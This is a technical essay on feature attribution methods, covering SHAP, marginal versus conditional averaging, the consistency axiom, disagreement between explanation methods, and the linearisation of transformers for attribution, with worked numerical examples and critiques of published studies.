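Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could also calculate what each method would return if it used the system's true slopes. The sizes of the contributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for the same family of methods, excluding one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. They correlated at only 0.19 to 0.33 with references built for other families. Agreement was poorest inside the lobes, where the network forecasts best. The researchers explain that errors grow slowly there,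 so a network can have the wrong slopes and still forecast well. However, the relationship between agreement and forecast error is weak. Agreement rose with a measure of how unevenly the system stretches small differences, and that measure correlated at only 0.23 with forecast error.

Baselines matter in the same way for real climate data. Higgs and colleagues describe an experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues with a network that predicts a year's global average temperature from a map of that year's temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the contributions explain why the prediction is 15.4 °C instead of 0 °C, and most of the total comes from the tropics and subtropics. With a baseline from 1850–1880, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlight land and the mid-latitude oceans. Only the second explanation is of much use to someone interested in climate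 change.

### Making a transformer linear at one input

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. It then updates these lists over many layers. Its attention steps replace each list with a weighted average of several tokens' lists, with weights that depend on the tokens. Its normalisation steps rescale each list to a standard size.

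*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that gradient times input does not preserve the total at either kind of step. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). Scaling the input doesn't change the output, which is the case m = 0, so the products add up to zero whatever the output is. In practice, software adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the total remains.

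In an attention step, changing a token changes both the values that enter the average and the weights. The gradient includes both effects, so the products of gradient and input no longer add up to the output. For a simplified case, Ali and colleagues prove that the discrepancy depends on the covariance between the tokens' values and the scores that determine their weights.

To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as fixed numbers when calculating the gradient. In the normalisation example, the standard deviation is 1, so with the divisor fixed at 1 the first output is x₁/2 − x₂/2. The products are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct output of 1. If attention gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to tokens with values of 4 and 1, the contributions are 3 and 0.25, which add up to the output of 3.25.

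The change takes a few extra commands and does not slow the calculation. In tests on text, images and molecules, it did better than existing methods on most tasks. But Ali and colleagues freeze only these two kinds of step, so biases and smooth activation functions elsewhere in the network can still leave a gap.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, closes most of that gap for models that have no biases in their linear layers. Many of these use activation functions such as Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid factor lies between 0 and 1. Golden freezes that factor too. Every step is then a fixed matrix times its input, and the steps multiply together into one matrix Jᵢ for each token. The model's final output, a predicted embedding for the next token, is

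y = J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ,

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and k is the number of tokens.

Golden checked this on models with up to 70 billion parameters from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The relative error is the standard deviation of the reconstruction error divided by that of the output. It was about one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers and one in a million with 32-bit numbers. The final version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit numbers. Because the error shrinks as numerical precision increases, it is almost certainly due to rounding. The ordinary gradient did not reproduce the output.

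A few directions accounted for most of each matrix's effect. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", some of the strongest directions corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". In a small pilot, Golden also applied the matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to other texts, and a model that was describing an unnamed painting began to describe the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrices capture something meaningful, although the examples are too few to show how reliably.

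### What freezing leaves unexplained

A frozen model reproduces the original model's output at one input, but its slopes are different. For example, Swish(−2) is −2 × 0.119, or −0.238. With the sigmoid factor frozen, the slope is 0.119, so raising z raises the frozen model's output. The true slope at −2 is −0.091, so a small increase in z lowers the actual output. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the linear function holds throughout a region. Golden notes that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance away from the original embeddings.

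There is also more than one way to freeze a model. The running example x₁x₂ equals 6 at (3, 2). Freezing x₁ at 3 gives x₂ a contribution of 6 and x₁ nothing, while freezing x₂ at 2 does the reverse. Both reproduce the prediction exactly. Llama 3 contains many products of this kind, because its activation function multiplies a Swish term by a second term that also depends on the input. Golden freezes the Swish term and gives the credit to the second term. Freezing the second term and Swish's sigmoid factor instead would reproduce the output equally well. The tiny reconstruction error therefore confirms that the arithmetic is correct, but it is not evidence for one division of credit over another.

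Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, also from 2025, freezes attention weights and normalisation divisors too, but replaces the remaining nonlinear layers with an approximation made of features that are easier to interpret. It then adds an error term at each layer and token so that the model's output is unchanged. The input to any one feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, plus a bias. In a made-up case, a feature's input of 5.0 might consist of 3.2 from earlier features, 0.9 from embeddings, 1.1 from error terms and −0.2 from the bias. The sum is exact by construction, but more than a fifth of it comes from uninterpreted error terms.

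The contributions here add up to an internal activation, and in Golden's work they add up to the output embedding. Neither total is a difference from an average. An analyst could get such a difference by computing each contribution for many reference texts and subtracting its mean, since the means add up to the average output. This would be straightforward for tabular data, but the result is hard to interpret for text because the fifth token of one sentence has little in common with the fifth token of another.

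Freezing attention also hides how the model computed the attention weights. In an attention step, the model sets these weights by matching one token, the query, against the others. Ali and colleagues point out that once the weights are treated as constants, the query gets no credit for them. In Golden's example, the word "Marin" might affect the prediction mainly by directing attention to "bridge". The frozen model would assign that contribution to "bridge", and the contributions would still add up to the right total.

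## How correlated features change the shares but not the total

When a feature is absent from a coalition, the explanation method has to fill in values for it, and there are two ways to choose them. Suppose a coalition contains only an apartment's floor area, 150 m², and the number of rooms is absent. Marginal averaging takes the number of rooms from all apartments, so the model also has to price 150 m² apartments with a single room. Conditional averaging takes it only from apartments of 150 m², most of which have several rooms. In symbols, the value of a coalition S is

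marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

where x_S stands for the explained input's values of the features in S, and X_rest for the varying values of the other features. Many papers use the names "interventional" and "observational" instead.

Both averages equal E[f(X)] for the empty coalition and f(x) for the full one, so the total is f(x) − E[f(X)] either way. Correlation affects only the coalitions in between, so it changes only how that total is split among the features.

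The total stays the same only if marginal averaging preserves the correlations among the absent features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) illustrates this with the model x₁x₂. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time, so the average prediction is 0.5. If software draws the two features separately, (1, 1) occurs only a quarter of the time and the average falls to 0.25. The contributions at (1, 1) then add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

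### Credit for an unused feature

The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second feature. Suppose both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. At (1, 1) the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so the contributions should add up to 1.

For these features, the average of x₁ among inputs with a given x₂ is 0.8x₂. The coalitions therefore have the following values:

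| Features in the coalition | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With marginal averaging, x₁ adds 1 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the contributions are 1 and 0. With conditional averaging they are

x₁: ½ [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.6,

x₂: ½ [(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.4.

The model never uses x₂, but someone who knows only that x₂ is 1 would expect a prediction of 0.8, so x₂ receives a conditional contribution for that information. The result is odder at (0, 1), where the prediction equals the average but the conditional contributions are −0.4 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂. The feature the model uses gets a negative contribution, even though its value is exactly average, because the prediction is lower than we would expect from x₂ alone.

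### Linear models with correlated features

In any linear model, marginal averaging gives exactly the centred contributions βⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), however strongly the features are correlated.

Lundberg and Lee must assume independent features to reach this formula because they define SHAP values with conditional averages. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so they replace them with marginal averages, which are the same if the features are independent. When features are correlated, the centred contributions only approximate SHAP values as Lundberg and Lee define them.

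For two features with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the conditional contributions are easy to work out if the features are normally distributed:

x₁: β₁x₁ + t,

x₂: β₂x₂ − t, where t = ½ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

Correlation moves an amount t from one feature's contribution to the other's, so the total does not change. Each contribution now depends on both features' values. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) finds that, in a linear model of genetic data, the marginal values equal the model's own terms, while the conditional values shift with the correlation. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) draws the same contrast for models with several outputs.

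The two kinds of averaging can give the same Shapley values for a single prediction even when the features are dependent. For f = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), t is zero and both give each feature a value of 1, however strong the correlation. So Sarpong and Commey go too far when they write that the values differ whenever the features are dependent.

### The two modes of SHAP's linear explainer

SHAP's `LinearExplainer` can do either calculation. According to SHAP's documentation, the user chooses by passing a "masker", an object that fills in absent features. The `Independent` and `Partition` maskers give marginal contributions, and the `Impute` masker gives conditional ones. The older `feature_perturbation` option has the settings "interventional" and "correlation_dependent", but the developers have deprecated it and plan to remove it.

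The conditional mode assumes that the features are normally distributed. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* explains how the software avoids working through every coalition for every prediction. Because the model is linear, its average prediction given the values of a coalition's features equals its prediction at the average input given those values. The contributions are then a fixed matrix times the differences between the input and the feature means. The software estimates this matrix once, from 1,000 random feature orderings by default, and reuses it for every prediction.

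As with KernelSHAP, sampling error does not affect the total. If the software sampled only one feature order in the worked example, it would return contributions of either 1 and 0 or 0.2 and 0.8, and both pairs add up to 1.

An older copy of SHAP's *_linear.py* computes the same base value in both modes, but its conditional mode can get the total wrong. It merges features that have a correlation of 1 by adding their coefficients and averaging their values, which works only if the features are on the same scale. For example, the bicycle model adds 9 rentals per degree Celsius, so the total should be 45 on a day 5 °C (9 °F) warmer than average. If the data also contained a Fahrenheit column that the model doesn't use, the code would multiply 9 by the average of 5 and 9 and give a total of 63. Standardising the features first avoids the problem.

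### The case for marginal averaging

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a causal argument based on the difference between the true features of a person or object and the numbers entered into the model. A house's floor area and number of rooms may be correlated for many reasons, but the entered numbers cause the model's output, and changing one leaves the others unchanged. To measure an entry's effect, we should therefore average over the other entries without conditioning on that entry. This requires no knowledge of how the true features affect each other.

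On this view, giving x₂ a contribution of 0.4 in the worked example is a mistake. It seems to break the dummy axiom, under which a feature that changes nothing gets no credit. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to the values of coalitions, which x₂ does change, from 0 to 0.8. The axiom therefore holds for the coalition values v but not for the model f, which users care about.

Sundararajan and Najmi add that conditional contributions can point the wrong way. In one of their examples, the model is 100x + y and the data consist of three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The contributions of y work out as follows:

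| Input | Marginal contribution of y | Conditional contribution of y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.67 | 16.08 |
| (1, 1) | 0.33 | −7.92 |

Raising y always raises the prediction but lowers y's conditional contribution. This is because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, where the prediction is high.

Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. With precise measurements, often no other row of the data shares any value with the explained input, so conditioning on any one feature leaves only the input itself. The first feature added then gets the whole total, and averaging over orders gives every feature an equal share, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The other seven received credit anyway, and adding a tiny amount of noise made all ten contributions identical. Treating nearby values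 as equal helps, but the contributions then depend on how close values must be to count as equal.

(Sundararajan and Najmi's own first choice is a single baseline input. Where no baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over random ones from the data, which is marginal averaging.)

### The case for conditional averaging

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) start by asking what we should expect the model to predict if we know only some of the features. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average prediction conditional on the features we know. For example, someone who knows that an apartment measures 150 m² would give little weight to the possibility that it has one room.

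The practical objection to marginal averaging is that it tests the model on inputs that cannot occur. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 and always equal, as in an example by Janzing and colleagues, and compare the model x₁ with x₁ + 100x₁(1 − x₂). The two models agree on (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only inputs that exist, but at (1, 0) the first returns 1 and the second returns 101. For the prediction at (1, 1), the contributions of x₁ and x₂ are:

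| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₁ + 100x₁(1 − x₂) | 25.5 and −25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

All four pairs add up to 0.5. The marginal contributions of 25.5 and −25 come entirely from an input that no user will ever submit, and training data don't constrain a model's output for such an input.

The causal reply is that the second model's output does change sharply with x₂, and a developer might want to know that before a data entry error produces a (1, 0). I find the objection much weaker for linear models, which handle an impossible input by adding the same terms in a new combination.

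Aas and colleagues also show that the choice between conditional and marginal averaging matters in practice. They explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, and sorted the features into 12 groups by correlation. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted probability of default the most under their conditional method and lowered it the most under marginal averaging.

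Experiments have not settled which side is right, because each team defined the true values in a way that assumed its own answer. Aas and colleagues simulated data and took the conditional Shapley values as the truth. For a linear model with three features, marginal averaging did worse than all their methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also simulated linear models with correlated features, but they took the centred contributions βⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), which marginal averaging estimates, as the truth, and marginal averaging did better.

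### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional averaging depends on the purpose. Marginal averaging is "true to the model" and suits people who want to know how a particular model reached its output, while conditional averaging is "true to the data" and suits people who use the model to learn about the world.

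Their example of the first purpose is a rejected loan applicant. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by contribution, and set the top features to their averages one by one. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because setting a feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly its marginal contribution. The test still illustrates the practical point that changing a feature the model does not use will not help an applicant get a loan.

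For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and give the rest coefficients of zero. Marginal averaging gives those other genes no credit, even if one of them is the real cause. Conditional averaging spreads the credit over the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

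But the researchers found a faster way to get a similar result. The elastic net, a relative of the lasso, spreads its coefficients over correlated features, so marginal contributions work well with it. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the matrix for the conditional method took six hours on a laptop. An analyst who wants a linear model to share credit among correlated features can often do so through the choice of model and still use the simple formula.

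Conditional averaging can reveal hidden dependence on a feature left out of the model, and changing the model does not replace this use. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation anyway, it received conditional credit, and the other features became less important. A lender could use the same approach to check for hidden dependence on a sensitive feature that its model excludes. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor might wrongly conclude from such credit that the model uses the feature. Both points are right, and an auditor can distinguish direct use from hidden dependence by computing both kinds of contribution.

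*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites the dispute as one reason to be cautious about using Shapley values at all outside narrow settings where their interpretation is clear. Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful for its own purpose. I think they are right about the linear case, where it is easy to say what each version measures.

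Recent work has not ended the disagreement, though software has moved towards marginal averaging. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of SHAP's method for tree models use marginal averaging by default, while the R package shapr, which Aas and colleagues began, offers many conditional estimators. The same paper provides confidence intervals for a feature's conditional importance across a whole population, but not for its contribution to one prediction.

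Conditional averaging does not reliably stabilize rankings either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two correlated features play the same role and have equal effects, their conditional ranking can flip when the model is retrained, just as their marginal ranking can. Its experiments used only SHAP's interventional mode, so the result for conditional contributions is supported only by the proof.

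## What a matching total says about consistency

The word "consistency" has four meanings in work on feature contributions. Contributions can be comparable between cases, so that €10,000 for floor area means the same for two apartments. They can be stable, so that repeated runs or retrained models give the same numbers. Different methods can agree about one prediction. Finally, Lundberg and Lee use the word for a formal axiom that a feature whose effect grows in every coalition must not lose credit. A matching total alone guarantees none of these, but it helps with comparing cases and, combined with the axiom, greatly narrows the ways to divide the credit.

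### Comparing two cases

If two explanations share a base value, it cancels when we subtract one total from the other:

[f(x) − E[f(X)]] − [f(x′) − E[f(X)]] = f(x) − f(x′).

The totals therefore differ by exactly as much as the predictions do, whatever the reference population. In a linear model, the same cancellation happens for each feature:

βⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) − βⱼ(x′ⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) = βⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ).

Štrumbelj and Kononenko write that contributions are "implicitly normalized" and so easier to compare. This is right for linear models as long as both cases have the same centre. Take f(x₁, x₂) = 20 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ again. At (12, 3), x₁ contributes 4 if it averages 10 in the reference population. At (14, 3), it contributes 0 if an analyst uses a different population, in which x₁ averages 14. The contribution is lower for the second input even though x₁ is higher. Methods that choose a separate set of neighbours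 for each case can cause the same problem.

For models with interactions, a shared centre is not enough. Suppose the model is x₁x₂, with independent features, and we compare the inputs (3, 2) and (2, 4) using two reference populations:

| Feature averages | Input | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 and 1 | (2, 4) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| | Difference | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
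| 0 and 1 | (3, 2) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0 and 1 | (2, 4) | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| | Difference | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The predictions are 6 and 8, so the totals differ by 2 in both populations. But x₁ contributes more to the first prediction in one population and more to the second in the other. If an analyst tells two customers that income helped one of them more than the other, that comparison may depend on the reference population.

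The same feature value can also receive different contributions at different points. When both features average 1, x₁ = 3 contributes 3 at (3, 2) and 5 at (3, 4). x₁ has a larger effect on this model's prediction when x₂ is high, so the difference isn't an error.

### The shares that a total leaves open

With p features, a matching total gives one equation for p contributions, so p − 1 of them remain undetermined. Moving any amount from one feature's contribution to another's leaves the total unchanged. Checking more predictions doesn't help, because each prediction has its own set of contributions. With 20 features and 1,000 predictions, there are 1,000 equations for 20,000 contributions.

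Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, show how much explanations with the same total can differ. They trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a two-year-old boy in second class, it gave a survival probability of 0.964. They explained this prediction with SHAP and with breakDown, which adds the features in a single order:

| Method | Age | Sex | Ticket class | Total |
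|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| breakDown: sex, class, age | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| breakDown: sex, age, class | 0.27 | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The totals are equal apart from rounding, but the second-class ticket slightly lowers the boy's prediction in one explanation and is the largest contribution in another. This happens because class and age interact. Knowing that a male passenger travelled in second class lowers the average prediction by 0.07, but raises it by 0.48 if he is already known to be two years old. These effects differ by 0.55, which is as large as the whole total.

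Gosiewska and Biecek conclude that people should not rely on additive explanations of such models. Their alternative, iBreakDown, reports age and class as a single item with a contribution of 0.535. They also suggest calculating the contributions for many random orders and showing how much each one varies. In an additive model, the contributions would not vary. I find this suggestion more useful because it keeps the Shapley value, which is the average over orders, and lets the reader see when that average hides an interaction.

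They also say that LIME disagrees with SHAP about signs, citing LIME coefficients of −0.16 for age, 0.41 for sex and −0.03 for class. Because all three signs are the reverse of SHAP's, the coefficients may refer to the probability of death, in which case the two methods agree on every sign.

Retraining can also change the shares without changing the total. The earlier models 2x₁ − 3x₂, −x₁ and −x₂ fit equally well when x₁ and x₂ are always equal. If both features average 10, the contributions at (12, 12) are 4 and −6 in the first model, −2 and 0 in the second, and 0 and −2 in the third, so the total is −2 every time. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves more generally that when features are collinear, no ranking of them is "faithful, stable, and complete". The proof, which its author checked in the proof language Lean, assumes only that there are similarly good models that rank the features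 differently. Sampling error also changes the shares between runs of KernelSHAP on a single model, while the total stays exact.

### The consistency axiom

The consistency axiom applies to a pair of models. If feature i changes the value of every coalition it joins by at least as much in the new model as in the old one, its contribution must not fall.

Some rules with the right total break the consistency axiom. For example, an equal split gives each feature 3.5 in the linear example at (12, 3), where the effects are 4 and 3. If the model changes to 20 + 2.5x₁ − x₂, the effects become 5 and 1, and each feature receives 3. The credit for x₁ falls from 3.5 to 3 even though its effect has grown in every coalition.

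Lundberg and Lee use a 1985 theorem by the game theorist Peyton Young to prove that only the Shapley values satisfy the consistency axiom and add up to the correct total. With two features, the argument is short. Let a be the change when x₁ joins the empty coalition, and c the change when x₂ does. Let I be the interaction, the extra change a feature makes if the other has already joined. The total is a + c + I.

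If a feature makes the same changes in two models, consistency applies in both directions, so its contribution must be the same in both. The contribution of x₁ can therefore depend only on a and I, and that of x₂ only on c and I. Rearranging the requirement that they add up to the total gives

φ₁ − a = c + I − φ₂.

The left side does not involve c and the right side does not involve a, so both sides must equal some amount g(I) that depends on the interaction alone:

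φ₁ = a + g(I),

φ₂ = c + I − g(I).

Each feature's contribution includes its own effect, and only the interaction remains to be divided. If the method treats the features alike, half of the interaction goes to each, which gives the Shapley values. For x₁x₂ at (3, 2), with both features averaging 1, the features' own effects are a = 2 and c = 1 and the interaction is I = 2, so the contributions are 3 and 2.

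The last step also needs symmetry, the third condition in Young's theorem. Lundberg and Lee call it redundant in their setting, but their theorem fails without it. Suppose a method always adds x₁ first and x₂ second. The contributions in the example are then 2 and 3, which add up to the right total. The method also satisfies consistency, because each contribution is the change a feature makes when it joins one particular coalition. If that change grows for every coalition, it grows for that one too. So breakDown with an order fixed in advance is as consistent, in this formal sense, as SHAP, but SHAP also treats features equally.

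The theorem also starts from fixed coalition values, which depend on how the analyst defines a feature's absence. For the model f = x₁, with a correlation of 0.8 between two standardised features, marginal and conditional averaging gave different contributions. Each pair of contributions is the Shapley solution for the coalition values produced by that averaging method.

The definition of absence even affects what counts as a growing effect. For the same model at (1, 3), doubling the coefficient of x₁ raises the contribution of x₁ from 1 to 2 with marginal averaging, but lowers it from −0.2 to −0.4 with conditional averaging. Someone who knows that x₂ is 3 expects x₁ to be 2.4, so learning that x₁ is only 1 lowers the expected prediction by 1.4 in the old model and by 2.8 in the new one. The axiom permits the fall because the effect of x₁ has not grown in every coalition, although a user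 who looks only at the coefficient would probably call it inconsistent.

### Agreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 routinely applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They judged agreement by the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the values were not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns numbers with a fixed total. These practitioners therefore make little use of a matching total when they compare methods.

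The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants using seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Agreement was worse on news articles, where two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when compared on patches of pixels. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

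Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair returns slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by a feature's value or its distance from a baseline. These two kinds of method can disagree even about a linear model. In the linear example at (12, 3), x₂ has the steeper slope (−3 against 2), but x₁ has the larger contribution (4 against 3).

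In defence of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey argue that when two explanations conflict, the question of which is correct is usually ill-posed, because each depends on assumptions about things like absence and the reference. They say researchers should report those assumptions. This is a good answer when two methods measure different things, but it doesn't justify conflicting estimates of the same quantity or help a user choose which quantity to ask for.

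Users seem to need that advice. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 people from universities and companies. In 86% of their answers about explanations that disagreed, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way of choosing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks so that explanation methods agree more about them, to an adjustable degree. This could spare users some confusion, but it would not show that the explanations are correct.

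### Testing explanations on models with known answers

Linear models allow a direct test of correctness, because their formulas show what each feature does. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, ran such a test on 40 tabular datasets, 20 for regression and 20 for classification. They compared LIME and KernelSHAP, each with 5,000 samples, and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one feature at a time with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. For the two kinds of classifier, they explained the log-odds. The scores are average rank correlations with the ground truth, where 1 means an identical ranking:

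| Model | LIME | KernelSHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues expected good explanations to score above about 0.7. They conclude that LIME and SHAP pass the test for linear regression but that people cannot trust them for high-stakes classification.

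The low score for logistic regression should make us suspicious of the test. The log-odds of a logistic regression are linear, and KernelSHAP uses only a function's outputs, so it treats them exactly like the predictions of a linear regression. The difference in scores must therefore come from the data or the scoring.

One likely cause is that the ground truth is the uncentred effect wⱼxⱼ, while SHAP's scores are centred. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version with 20 datasets, explicitly compares wⱼxⱼ with the score from LIME or SHAP.

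This should hardly matter for numerical features, because the researchers standardised them, so centring subtracts almost nothing. But they turned categorical features into columns of zeros and ones, apparently without centring the columns. In the city from earlier, half of the apartments are in the centre, 30% in the east and 20% in the west, and the coefficients are €40,000, €10,000 and €0. For an apartment in the west, all three columns have an uncentred effect of zero, but their centred contributions are −€20,000, −€3,000 and €0. A perfect SHAP explanation would therefore rank the centre column far above features that the ground truth places ahead of it.

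The scores fit this account. Six of the classification datasets have no categorical features. Averaging the published scores for logistic regression separately gives:

| Datasets | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 6 without categorical features | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 14 with categorical features | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two groups differ in other ways, but a drop to almost exactly zero is hard to attribute to the explanation methods. For naive Bayes, the mismatch extends to numerical features because each feature's term in the log-odds is a curve, and its average need not be zero even when the feature's average is.

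Centring does not fully explain the scores. The Haberman dataset has only three features, all numerical, so KernelSHAP can cover every coalition and should be exact, but it scored 0.461. When Rahnama and colleagues rescaled features to run from 0 to 1, which moves their averages away from zero, SHAP's average score for logistic regression rose slightly, from 0.212 to 0.239. The centring problem alone would suggest a fall.

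The scoring shows other signs of trouble. In any additive model, LPI equals the centred contribution with its sign reversed. Rahnama and colleagues used the absolute values of the explanations' scores, so LPI and exact SHAP values should have had the same ranking and the same accuracy. Yet on linear regression LPI scored 0.677 and SHAP scored 0.920. The researchers attribute this gap to an advantage of additive explanations, but it more likely reflects a difference in reference data or implementation. They also report a cosine similarity of only 0.075 between SHAP and the ground truth for linear regression, where exact contributions would score 1. Comparing absolute values with signed ones would produce a figure near zero, and they don't make clear whether they also took absolute values of the ground truth.

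The study is weak evidence that KernelSHAP fails on logistic regression, and better evidence that a change of convention can easily reorder the features. Uncentred effects and centred contributions each add up exactly to a known total, but they can rank the features in unrelated orders. LIME's coefficients have a further problem because they depend on how LIME bins the features and need not add up to either total.

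### Inferring how the model behaves nearby

A more fundamental criticism applies even when the contributions are calculated correctly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can infer from the contributions how the prediction would respond to a change in a feature. They consider methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that are both complete (their word for local additivity) and "linear", meaning that in an additive model each feature's contribution depends only on its own term.

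The user wants to distinguish two possible behaviours of the model, such as rising or falling, while feature j stays within a distance δ of its current value. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature's range extends beyond this interval on both sides, and the reference population includes some values outside the interval.
- The possible models include every function that follows either behaviour inside the interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition if the behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

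Suppose a rule uses the contributions to choose between the two behaviours. Its sensitivity is its chance of detecting one behaviour, and its specificity is its chance of correctly recognising the other, each measured on the model for which that chance is lowest. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any such rule the two chances add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

Suppose two models each have a single feature x, half the reference population is at x = −1 and half is at x = 1, and we explain the prediction at x = 0. Near zero, one model equals x and the other equals −x, but both then bend to output −1 at x = −1 and at x = 1. Each model predicts 0 at the explained input and −1 on average, so by completeness the feature's contribution is +1 in both, even though one model is rising at that input and the other is falling. By changing the outputs at −1 and 1, we could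 give the feature any contribution without altering either model near zero. The linearity condition extends the argument to models with more features, because the other features can have no effect.

This theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, and it limits what users can learn from them. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

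The theorem is about worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study the average case for simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1, if xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1 in the reference population, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, if n = 2, x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6, then the contribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

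They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and used each explanation method to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler local methods, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

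The experiment on direction is less damaging than it looks, because its rule would do badly even for a linear model. The rule predicts that raising a feature will raise the output if the contribution exceeds a threshold, whether the feature is above or below its average. But in a linear model, a positive coefficient gives every below-average value a negative contribution. A user who also knows the average can recover the coefficient exactly by dividing the contribution by xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]. The rule's flaw probably also helps explain why integrated gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum. No value is below the minimum, so in a linear model the contribution then has the same sign as the coefficient.

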